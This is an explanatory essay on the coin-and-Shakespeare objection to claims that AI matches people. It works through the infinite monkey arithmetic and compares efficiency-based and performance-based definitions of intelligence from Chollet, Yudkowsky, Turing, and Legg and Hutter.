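# The Shakespeare-and-coin argument: does the cost of producing AI outputs undercut claims that machines match people?

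## The argument and the arithmetic of the coin

The Shakespeare-and-coin argument is an objection to the claim that computer programs now match people at intellectual work. Someone who flips a coin for long enough, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, will eventually write out the complete works of Shakespeare in the code that computers use for text, but nobody would call the coin a playwright. People who apply this argument to artificial intelligence (AI) think its best results deserve the same suspicion, because the public sees an essay or a contest score that equals a person's but not the computation and discarded trials behind it.

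The target is a claim of parity, meaning that a machine's output on a task is as good as a person's, judged by the output alone. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement of its model o1, contains a typical one. On a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 scored higher than experts with doctorates whom the company had recruited to answer the same questions. (OpenAI added that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.)

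A model of this kind is a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, its developers run an enormous amount of text through the program and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of task, as Newport explains in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, the model attempts problems, and software strengthens whatever led to the answers that scored well. The cost of all this is the training cost, which the developer pays once. When people use the model, it produces one token, adds it to the text and produces the next. The cost of producing one more answer is the marginal cost. Developers can spend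 heavily at this stage too, by letting the model reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping one. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more computation in training and with more in use.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A coin, if someone flips it for long enough, will produce the works of Shakespeare.
2. Nobody gives the coin any credit for this, because of what the search cost: an astronomical number of failures stand behind the one success.
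3. AI outputs that match people's also rest on a vast search.
4. So outputs that match people's do not show that the machine has matching ability.

This is an argument by analogy, and it needs a general rule to get from the coin to the machine, something like "a match is no evidence of ability if the search behind it was vast enough". The coin makes this rule look obvious only if the size of the search is the reason for denying the coin credit, and some philosophers have had a different reason. R. G. Collingwood argued in 1938 that art cannot come about by accident, and mocked anyone who could identify Shakespeare's works with a series of printed letters. On that view, a coin that produced *Hamlet* at the first attempt would deserve no more credit than one that took an eternity. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin took the opposite side, holding that a copy typed by a monkey by chance would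 be as much an instance of the work as the author's own manuscript. The argument from cost does not depend on settling this dispute, because it concerns what a matching text is evidence of, whatever the text's standing as literature.

The argument depends even more on the word "search". Search cost covers everything spent to obtain an output, including discarded attempts, computation, data and human labour. But the same number of attempts can reflect very different processes. A thief who knows nothing about a padlock with four wheels of ten digits each may have to try all 10,000 combinations. This is blind search, which tries candidates at random or in any arbitrary order, with no information about which are closer to the goal. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 trials are enough. This is guided search, in which earlier feedback or prior knowledge shapes the order of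 the attempts. Tossing a coin is completely blind search. The premises do not establish whether training a language model is blind in any comparable sense.

The story also has an unstated requirement for a checker, which is a person, program or test that recognises a good output among the candidates. The flipping does not stop by itself at the last line of *The Tempest*, so somebody has to compare the results with a copy of Shakespeare they already have. Jorge Luis Borges saw this difficulty in his 1939 essay "The Total Library", where he imagined a library of every possible book, including the true ones, and generations of readers passing through without finding a tolerable page.

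### How long "eventually" is

*The Merry Wives of Windsor* contains the line "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late", which has 50 characters, including spaces. Computers commonly store a character as eight bits, each a 0 or 1, so the line is one particular string of 400 bits. Each coin flip supplies one bit and so doubles the number of possible strings. Two flips can produce 4 strings, ten can produce 1,024, and 400 can produce 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120. The line is one of these equally likely strings.

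When each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average, which is why a player waits an average of six throws for a six. For the line, the average is 2.6 × 10^120 tries of 400 flips each. Success is not guaranteed by that point. The chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which is about 37% after 1/p tries and about 0.005% after ten times as many. As N grows, this chance shrinks towards zero for any p above zero. It follows that an endless random sequence contains any given finite text with probability 1. This result is usually called the infinite monkey theorem when the random source is a monkey at a typewriter. The proof is sound and applies to a sonnet or a library, but it sets no upper limit on the wait.

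Physics limits how many times the coin can be flipped. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated how many elementary operations, such as flipping one bit, all the matter in the observable universe can have performed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics ties the rate at which a system can change its state to its energy, so Lloyd combined the available energy and time to get no more than about 10^120 operations. *The Observer World* (2026), a paper on cryptography, puts the total nearer 10^121, which is about 2^402. A computer made of the entire universe that spent nearly fourteen billion years repeatedly flipping 400 bits would therefore have had between one chance in a thousand and one in a hundred of producing that line once. Each additional character multiplies the expected number of tries by 256.

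In a short calculation posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, girving (2016) put the complete works of Shakespeare at 5,458,199 characters, or 43,665,592 bits. There are about 10^13,144,653 possible strings of that length. Written out in full, that number would be more than twice as long as the works themselves.

These figures depend on the code. Eight bits can encode 256 symbols, most of which Shakespeare never needed, and a typewriter with 30 keys would reduce the expected number of tries for the 50-character line to about 7 × 10^73. Woodcock and Falletta used such a keyboard in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, and their other assumptions were generous. They assumed that 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the present population, would each press one key a second without a break until the universe reaches its final state of uniform temperature in 10^100 years. A single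 chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its lifetime. All of them together, over the whole future of the universe, have a chance of about 6 × 10^-15,043 of typing the children's book *Curious George*, which has some 1,800 words. For Shakespeare's works, the expected number of keystrokes is about 10^7,448,366. Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite monkey theorem is misleading when applied to a finite universe. They class it with the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble whose average payout is infinite in theory but which no real bank could pay.

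The table gives the length of text for which the expected number of blind tries roughly equals the budget, on the charitable assumption that each operation or keystroke produces a complete try.

| Budget | Tries | Characters, coin (8 bits each) | Characters, 30 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million monkeys, one key a second, for a million years | 3.2 × 10^19 | 8 | 13 |
| A billion machines, a billion tries a second each, since the Big Bang | 4.3 × 10^35 | 15 | 24 |
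| The chimpanzees of Woodcock and Falletta, for 10^100 years | 6.4 × 10^112 | 47 | 76 |
| All matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang (Lloyd) | 10^120 | 50 | 81 |

From the top row to the bottom, the budget grows by a factor of about 10^100, but the coin gains only about forty characters. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds less than half a character, so the result hardly depends on which estimate of the universe we use or how fast we assume the monkeys type.

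Small trials agree with the formula for short strings. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare—Eventually* describes a 2024 experiment by the data analyst Ergon Cugler de Moraes Silva, whose program generated random characters until it matched "T", then "To", and so on toward the full text of Hamlet's question. Matching "To be" took about 345 million characters on average and about 18 minutes. Cugler gave up on the rest and extrapolated that the full sentence would need about 2.7 × 10^69 characters.

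One might object that no AI system has to reproduce a particular line of Shakespeare. Any good line would do, and there are a great many good lines. This is right, and the sum is easy to adjust, since the expected number of tries is the number of possible strings divided by the number of acceptable ones. Suppose that 10^27 different lines of 50 characters would please a reader just as well. The coin still needs 2.6 × 10^93 tries on average. (Weighting a typewriter's keys by the letter frequencies of English would help as well, though not nearly enough.)

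The arithmetic creates a problem for the argument it was meant to support. Coin flips have never produced a line like this and never will, so a machine that produces a readable page with the computing power available cannot be searching blindly. The "vast search" behind AI outputs must therefore be guided. The argument is supposed to be settled by the fact that the coin deserves no credit, but flipping a coin is blind search, so a defender has to show that the same verdict applies to guided search.

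### From Borel's monkeys to o1

The coin is a variant of the typing monkeys, since a monkey at a typewriter with only two keys, 0 and 1, is equivalent to a coin. In an older version, Cicero asked whether a great quantity of letters, thrown on the ground, might spell the *Annals* of the poet Ennius, and doubted that chance could produce even a single verse. The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the monkeys in *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (Borel, 1913), which is about statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat by the motions of enormous numbers of molecules. He imagined a million monkeys typing ten hours a day and producing exact copies of all the books in the world's richest libraries. He argued that this would not happen, and that even a brief breach of the laws of statistical mechanics was less likely still.

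Arthur Eddington, the British astronomer, used the image in the same way in 1928. He wrote that an army of monkeys might type all the books in the British Museum, and that the odds of this were better than the odds of the molecules in a vessel all returning to one half of it. According to Barrow (2005), in *Outer space*, the complete works of Shakespeare became the standard target only later, after many retellings. Borel and Eddington used the monkeys to illustrate what never happens, whereas the popular version emphasizes that it must happen eventually.

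People have tried random typing, more or less seriously. In 2002 lecturers and students from the University of Plymouth left a keyboard with six macaques at Paignton Zoo for seven weeks and got five pages consisting almost entirely of the letter S. Barrow reports that by January 2005 a website that simulated random typing had matched 24 characters of *Henry IV, Part 2*, after about 2.7 × 10^39 simulated monkey-years.

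The clearest recent use of the monkeys against AI is a remark by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *The GPT Era Is Already Ending*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Matteo Wong (2024) quotes her reaction to o1 and the kind of progress it represented: "This is back to a million monkeys typing for a million years". Wong replies that OpenAI's technology in effect compresses those years into seconds, which the company sees as an advantage of machines over biology.

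Taken literally, neither the remark nor the reply matches the arithmetic. A million monkeys typing for a million years could expect to get about as far as "Better three" and the space after it. In the contest Wong mentions, o1 had 10,000 submissions per problem and the human contestants had 50. Blind luck contributed very little to o1's score, because 10,000 blind guesses can be expected to get only about 13 bits right, less than two characters of text. Bender was presumably not offering a calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use. Someone with that view is unlikely to take a contest score as a sign of intelligence, whatever the limit on submissions.

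### Three conclusions that people draw

The short passage in which Wong quotes Bender contains three complaints that are easy to confuse. Bender's monkeys suggest that the machine has no intelligence. The figures of 50 and 10,000 submissions suggest that the contest was unfair. OpenAI's plans for data centres that would each need the power of about five large nuclear reactors suggest that the achievement may not be worth the resources it takes.

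To say that the machine is not intelligent is to say that it succeeded through luck or brute repetition rather than competence, a stable disposition to succeed at a kind of task. The natural test is a new task. If a coin had somehow produced the line about three hours and a minute, its odds on the next line of that length would still be one in 2.6 × 10^120, because nothing in the coin has changed. If a program keeps succeeding at problems that are new to it, the comparison with the coin no longer holds, however much its electricity costs.

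If a comparison is unfair, the fault is in the test. When one chess player has a week for each move and the other has a minute, the result is a poor guide to which of them is stronger, but nobody would infer that the winner cannot play chess. The remedy is a matched-budget comparison, in which people and machines get the same time, money or number of attempts, though the machine may well win that too.

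Whether the achievement is uneconomic depends on prices, which change. The same answer from the same model can be prohibitively expensive one year and cheap the next, even though the model's abilities are the same. People can be uneconomic too. A brilliant barrister may charge more than a client can afford, but that doesn't make the barrister any less skilled at law.

The coin fails on all three counts at once. This accounts for much of its persuasive force, but it also means the example does not help us judge a system that fails on only one. The premises do not support the boldest of the three conclusions, that the machine is not intelligent. Even if they are all true, they show only that a matching output is poor evidence of ability. A critic would need a further reason to conclude that the ability is missing.

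## The view that a result means little until its cost is known

One way to supply that reason is to define intelligence as efficiency, so that a system's intelligence depends partly on the resources it used. On this view, hearing that a machine has matched a person is like hearing that a car has driven 500 miles when the question was its fuel economy. The distance may be impressive, but nobody can work out the fuel economy without knowing how much petrol the car used. The view also gives the coin argument the general rule it lacked, because the resources a search uses then bear on intelligence by definition.

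### Skill that a developer can buy

The best-known version of this view is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet complained that AI researchers kept comparing the skill of machines and people at particular tasks, such as board games. He argued that developers can "buy" as much skill at a given task as they like, with unlimited training data or by building knowledge of the task into the program. The score then mostly reflects that data and built-in knowledge, and it hides how well the system would cope with something new.

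Skill at chess impresses us in a person because nobody is born knowing the game. A person who plays it well had to learn it, using a general ability that would have served for many other skills. We can infer the ability from the skill because we know how people acquire such skills, but the inference fails for a machine that acquired them differently. Chollet uses this to answer the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. He thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program is that of the researchers who wrote it.

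Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the priors and the training have covered.

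To put all three on one scale, Chollet treats a way of doing a task as a computer program, and takes the shortest program that does the task well enough. The priors, P, are the fraction of that program's information that the system has at the start. Experience, E, adds up similar fractions, lesson by lesson. The generalisation difficulty, G, is the fraction still missing from the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Each task then contributes roughly

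skill × G / (P + E)

to the system's intelligence. The full formula also weights the tasks by their value and averages over them, and over the different courses that training might take.

Suppose the shortest good program for a task is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 100 of those bits (P = 0.1), gets 400 from training (E = 0.4) and has to work out the other 500 (G = 0.5). If it reaches a skill of 1, it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), which is 1. A second learner starts from the same point and reaches the same skill, but needs the same lessons many times over. Information it failed to absorb counts as new when it is repeated, so its E might reach 1.9. Its score would then be 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9), or 0.25, although the two learners would get the same result on a test of skill alone.

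The formula also deals with the opposite of the coin's cheat, a printer that has *Hamlet* in its memory and produces the play at the first attempt. Its starting state contains the whole solution, which leaves nothing to work out, so G is zero and the printer scores zero. The coin also scores practically zero, because Chollet defines skill as an average over all possible tests, and one lucky success among an astronomical number of failures hardly changes an average. This reason is not part of the coin argument, and it does not depend on the cost of the flips.

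Chollet proposes comparing people and machines on tasks both can learn, at the same level of skill and with similar priors. By his measure, the one that needed less experience to reach that level is the more intelligent. Equal skill is therefore a precondition for the comparison, and a language model is at a disadvantage because it is trained on far more text than any person could read.

Chollet built a test called ARC along these lines. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Neither the test-taker nor its developer is supposed to have seen the test puzzles. The test-taker gets three tries, but a typical grid is nine squares by ten, in up to ten colours, so it can be filled in 10^90 ways and random guessing is almost certain to fail.

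Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills to guide research, not as the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. That seems right, and it means a machine could be inefficient and still be intelligent.

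The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task, and Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would usually be impractical. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. People and language models do not have similar priors, so the definition is hardest to apply to the comparison that critics of parity care about.

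It is not even clear whether pretraining counts as experience or as priors. Chollet distinguishes the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. When developers train a neural network to play one game, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program with no intelligence of its own. A language model that picks up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt is harder to place. If we treat it as a finished product, its pretraining was experience, and E has no upper limit. If we treat it as the learner, its pretraining counts as priors, and P can never exceed 1, however much text the model was trained on. Depending on this choice, the same model could look inefficient or fairly efficient.

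### The size of the target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had proposed a different measure eleven years earlier in *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The essay begins with the atoms of a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any of the ways to arrange them make a car, so a designer who finds one has hit a tiny target in an enormous space.

The feat can be measured by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, judged by the standards of the process that produced it. This share is the chance that a random pick would do as well. The number of times 1 must be halved to reach it is the process's optimisation power in bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

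Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power*, published soon afterwards, uses a play of Shakespeare's quality as its example of a target far smaller than one in a trillion. For the 50-character line, allowing, as before, for 10^27 equally good lines, the figure is about 310 bits.

Taken alone, this measure gives the coin the highest score, because the line is equally rare whether it came up on the first try or after the whole life of the universe. Readers noticed this at once. A comment under *Optimization* said that the "best" algorithm would usually be an exhaustive search, and another under the later post objected that the number of trials was missing. In a separate forum discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already includes costs implicitly, since a system that only calculates and never achieves anything scores zero. But waste lowers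 the score only when it prevents the system from succeeding.

The post itself has a better answer, which is to divide optimisation power by the resources used: "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization." Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which produced the butterfly when no engineer could. It still counts as stupid by human standards because it needed an entire planet of organisms to do it. In a third post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, he adds that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would have far surpassed biology.

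*Optimization* also mentions another possible denominator, the amount of earlier thought that went into making the system. This matters for anything that people design. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, whereas the machine had to search for good moves afresh in every game. A thousand wins therefore count as one achievement if only the programmers get the credit, but as a thousand if the machine does. The same choice arises for a language model, which has a single training cost and a marginal cost for every answer.

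Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, someone who signed as Toby compared two tasks. The first is to write a program that outputs ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code will do it. The second is to output ten million bits that form a pleasant song when played as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so the song scores fewer bits, although it is much harder to compose. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we instantly think of a short program for it, and that someone who could only try strings at random would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of rarity. The score is inadequate on its own as a measure of intelligence, but Chollet's emphasis on the shortest program helps, because the program for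 the first task is tiny.

### Chance as the zero point

Dividing by the number of attempts is a crude correction. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), a paper on decision-making with limited resources, suggests a better one. It describes an agent that draws options at random until one falls inside a target. If each draw hits the target with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, as the coin does.

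They then ask how a measure of the cost of deciding should behave. It should depend only on p, rise as the target gets rarer, and add up when a search narrows its options in stages. Since the probabilities of successive stages multiply, the measure has to turn multiplication into addition, and only a logarithm does that. The cost is therefore

(1/α) × log(1/p)

where α is a positive number that sets the unit. Ortega and colleagues call this the decision complexity. Because 1/p is also the expected number of draws, the cost grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, so each doubling of the tries adds the same amount.

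The coin needs about 2^310 tries on average to produce the 310-bit line. Hitting that target is worth 310 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of tries is also 310. With α set to 1, the difference between the two is zero. The coin has done no better than chance, which is the intuition behind the original story.

Suppose instead that a program writes 10,000 candidate lines and a reader picks out one that is just as good. As with o1's 10,000 contest submissions, the extra tries account for only about 13 bits, here out of 310. The remaining 297 need some other explanation. (If we had divided by the number of tries, the program would have scored 0.031 bits per try, against 310 for a program that needed only one. That would make it look ten thousand times less able because of an advantage worth 13 bits.)

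The other explanation might be access to information rather than cleverness. For the thief whose padlock clicks, one combination in 10,000 is a target of 13.3 bits, and the logarithm of the thief's 40 tries is 5.3, so the thief beats chance by 8 bits. But this thief need not be any cleverer than one whose padlock is silent, because the clicks supplied the information. Similarly, the printer with *Hamlet* in its memory beats chance by as much as anything could, entirely because of that memory.

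A surplus over chance therefore shows that information came from somewhere, and Chollet's priors and experience help us look for the source. Subtracting the number of tries shows that the coin succeeded by luck, but we also have to account for stored knowledge to see that the printer only reproduced what it was given. A critic who did both could claim that, after allowing for luck, what the developers built in and what the training data contained, little is left that the system worked out for itself. This objection is serious and much more precise than "the search was vast", but nobody can establish it by pointing to the size of a data centre.

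### Which costs count

This view measures achievement relative to the resources used, so the verdict depends on which resource is counted. Time is perhaps the worst choice. A mathematician might need ten years to find a proof that a colleague who has read the same books finds in one. If intelligence were achievement per year, the first would be a tenth as intelligent as the second, which seems absurd when the proofs are equally deep. A comment reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a forum page that reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's post, makes the converse point. Bits per second would rise in proportion to a computer's clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

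Chollet's formula does not count time, so someone who thinks for a decade but learns from few examples scores as highly as someone who does the same in an afternoon. It gives a lower score to someone who needs the same lesson many times. That is closer to how teachers judge their pupils, though it is still a little harsh on anyone who needs twice the usual reading to reach an original idea.

The formula does not account for electricity use either. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency that others might add, and expects them to matter in specialised applications. So the definition as it stands does not support a critic who objects to the power consumption of a model like o1. Generating 10,000 answers and throwing away 9,999 carries no penalty under the formula, provided that the system learns nothing from the rejections.

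If several resources count, someone has to set an exchange rate between them. Ortega and colleagues use a number, α, to set how much benefit a decision must bring to justify one more bit of deliberation. Their central assumption is that every limit on the agent can be condensed into α. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it leaves open what α should be when a person has used little data over many years and a machine has used a lot of data over few.

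Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by resources was "very naive". *Economic Definition of Intelligence* compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both minds achieve the same number of bits per operation, but the second is probably much better designed, because it used only twice the computation to hit a target about a trillion times rarer.

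Yudkowsky objects to using market prices as the exchange rate, as economists do when they compare unlike things, because the result would depend on the judgment of whoever sets the prices: "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." A model would also count as more intelligent whenever chips got cheaper, even if the model itself had not changed. The trade-offs a mind makes between its own resources do not settle the exchange rate either. If it would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be using its processor poorly.

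Yudkowsky's fallback is a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This avoids exchange rates between resources, but it gives no ranking when one side uses more of one resource and less of another. Most comparisons between people and language models are like this, because the model was trained on far more text than the person has read, and the person takes far longer to write a page. Defenders of the efficiency view therefore have to either rely on disputable exchange rates or accept that most of these comparisons have no ranking.

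José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to test people, animals and machines on a common footing, instead builds computation into the difficulty of the task. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying out candidates and checking them. Systems then get credit for succeeding at tasks that require a long search. But Hernández-Orallo argues that to evaluate the system itself, we need to know only whether it acts properly and in due time, not its size or how many computing steps it uses. Varying the task from one trial to the next guards against rote learning, because a memorised answer is then no use. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks that taking search seriously requires counting the machine's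 own computation against it.

### Parity as the wrong goal

The same suspicion of parity has a social version, which differs from Chollet's and Yudkowsky's in what it blames the cost for. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, attack what they call "actually existing AI", meaning the pursuit of autonomous machines that equal and then surpass people across the board. The seven authors, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Michael Jordan, call this pursuit a "wasteful imitation of human comparative advantages". They would prefer technology that helps people think and work together, with Wikipedia as one model. Their epigraph comes from Edgar Allan Poe's essay on a chess-playing "automaton" that many admirers took for a pure machine. (It had a human player hidden inside.)

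Their main cost figure is the $1 billion that, by their account, Microsoft invested through OpenAI in a single year to develop the language model GPT-3. OpenAI then had about 150 employees, so this comes to nearly $7 million per employee. They compare this to Soviet investment in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

The comparison with Gosplan reflects their worry that so few people direct so much capital. They think the goal of parity makes this worse. Judging a system by the intelligence it shows on its own gives developers a reason to put as many resources as possible "inside the box" and to involve as few people as possible, because the result then looks more like the machine's own achievement. They also object to defining AI as a set of software tools, since this leaves out the labour and natural resources that keep it running.

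Siddarth and colleagues make three claims about cost: that the money is going to the wrong projects, that it concentrates power, and that a narrow picture of the technology hides some of what it consumes. None of these implies that GPT-3's sentences were lucky, or that their quality should be marked down for each dollar spent. They also grant that many of the underlying techniques have genuine uses.

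Their economic evidence is also less specific than what they criticise. They say that the focus on imitating people is already slowing productivity growth, but the slowdown they describe began in the 1970s, long before anyone trained a large language model. It may support a general worry about technology that replaces workers, but it doesn't show what a particular machine's output is worth. A fall in price wouldn't answer their objection either. A system that equalled a good doctor for a few pence per consultation would do well on most measures of efficiency, but they could still ask why its makers had set out to replace the doctor.

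## The view that the result and its price per use are what count

Some people think we should judge a machine by what it can do and what each use costs. On their view, the money and failures that went into producing it have no bearing on its ability. A patient who got the right diagnosis from such a machine for a few pence would probably not ask what it had cost to develop, and they think the patient would be right not to.

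### Turing's test

The classic case for judging by performance is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

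In Turing's test, the judge sees only typed answers. Turing did not want a machine to lose because it would do badly in a beauty competition, or a man to lose because he is slower than an aeroplane. The judge also cannot see how the machine was made. Turing's rules allow a machine that its engineers cannot explain because they built it by a "largely experimental" method, which is a fair description of a language model.

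Turing considered how much work it would take to build such a machine. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers could finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, and the experimenter would have to try others to see which learned best. Turing compared this process to evolution, but hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and recommended including a random element in that search.

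So Turing expected that producing any machine that did well would take a long search with many discarded attempts, and he didn't count this against the machine. He could have accepted the third premise of the coin argument without changing his test. The coin would still fail, because the interrogator makes up the questions during the conversation, and a lucky answer to one question doesn't help with the next.

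The test does, however, set a rough limit on how long a machine can take to answer, because one that took a year over each reply would be recognised as a machine. Its makers can still spend any amount beforehand.

### Universal intelligence

Turing's test relies on human judges and takes human conversation as its standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a scale that could measure any agent, including a fly or a chess computer. They defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula.

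In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

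The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule. Given everything that has happened so far, the rule assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
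- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

Each extra bit in the description of an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Earning half the available reward in the first therefore adds 512 times as much to the score as a perfect performance in the second. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and it gives higher scores to agents that notice simple patterns. The chess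 computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment.

The formula does not include computing resources. The term π specifies which action follows which history, but not how long the agent took to choose it or how much electricity it used. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. The formula also leaves out the resources used in training, because it takes the finished agent as given.

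The formula does take account of how quickly an agent learns once it is in an environment. Legg and Hutter recognise that someone who tries a vast number of solutions may eventually succeed without much intelligence. Because the total reward is limited, an agent that spends too long on poor actions can miss most of it. But this applies only to attempts the agent makes as actions; as in Chollet's formula, answers it generates and discards internally don't lower its score.

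Legg and Hutter still rank the coin at the bottom, because they place agents that act at random below all others except those actively trying to do badly. V is an average, like skill in Chollet's definition, so a lucky success barely affects it. This weakens the second premise of the coin argument. The coin's poor average performance is reason enough to deny it credit, and that reason does not apply to a machine that performs well on average.

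### Superfluous or wrong

Some definitions of intelligence include efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, called intelligence the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter reply that such a condition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If computing power is always limited, every real agent already works under that limit, so the definition does not need to mention it. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to say that the astonishing machines that resulted were not intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. We would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

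I think most people would agree about the rat, but they might still find it more remarkable than the person, and a biologist would want to know how its brain did so much with so little. Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI research. This treats efficiency as a property of an intelligent system, not as part of what intelligence is. The difference between this view and Yudkowsky's "efficient optimization" is partly about which quantity to call intelligence.

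Under this definition, the highest score goes to AIXI, an agent that nobody could build. AIXI considers every environment in E that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer, however fast, can do this, because no program can work out K for every environment. A critic may reasonably wonder whether a definition can be right if its best example is impossible.

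Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does not also have to be a practical test. Mathematicians can define randomness, for example, even though no finite series of tests can prove that an endless sequence of digits is random. AIXI also serves as an upper limit, like the ideal frictionless engine that engineers compare real engines with.

Hutter had earlier tried to design a version of AIXI that a computer could run. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the ideal version as a program at least as intelligent as any other with the same time limit, but warns that it may not exist. The version he could construct needs far more computing time. According to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, matching every program up to a given length in bits multiplies the computing time by 2 to the power of that length. For programs of only 400 bits, the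 factor is 2^400, which is also the average number of tries it takes to produce the line from *The Merry Wives of Windsor* by flipping a coin. The paper calls the system "practically useless" for chess even without this factor, because it is guaranteed only to beat brute-force players that are themselves poor.

This system searches on the same scale as the coin, yet it ranks high because it would repeat its enormous calculation at every step and do well every time. Nobody could run it, which is a good reason not to build it, but that hardly means its success would be luck.

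The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar objection. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It could pass Turing's test, yet it seems to have no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter say that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or relies on such a table, provided that it solves a huge range of problems. Their position is consistent, although many readers will side with Block.

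In practice, this extreme choice does not arise. A table with one reply to every possible message of 100 characters, typed on 30 keys, would need about 5 × 10^147 entries. On Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe has not performed enough operations since the Big Bang to write them down. Any machine that copes with free conversation must therefore use a more compact method than looking up whole messages. Smaller tables are possible, though, and a program that had memorised the answers to one popular exam could do very well on it. Legg and Hutter's formula would give this program a low score, because the exam is only one environment among infinitely many. But a real test can cover only a sample of environments, and if the answers to that sample were in the training data, the score is misleading. So even someone who accepts their definition has a reason to ask how a machine was made, to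 find out whether its results are representative.

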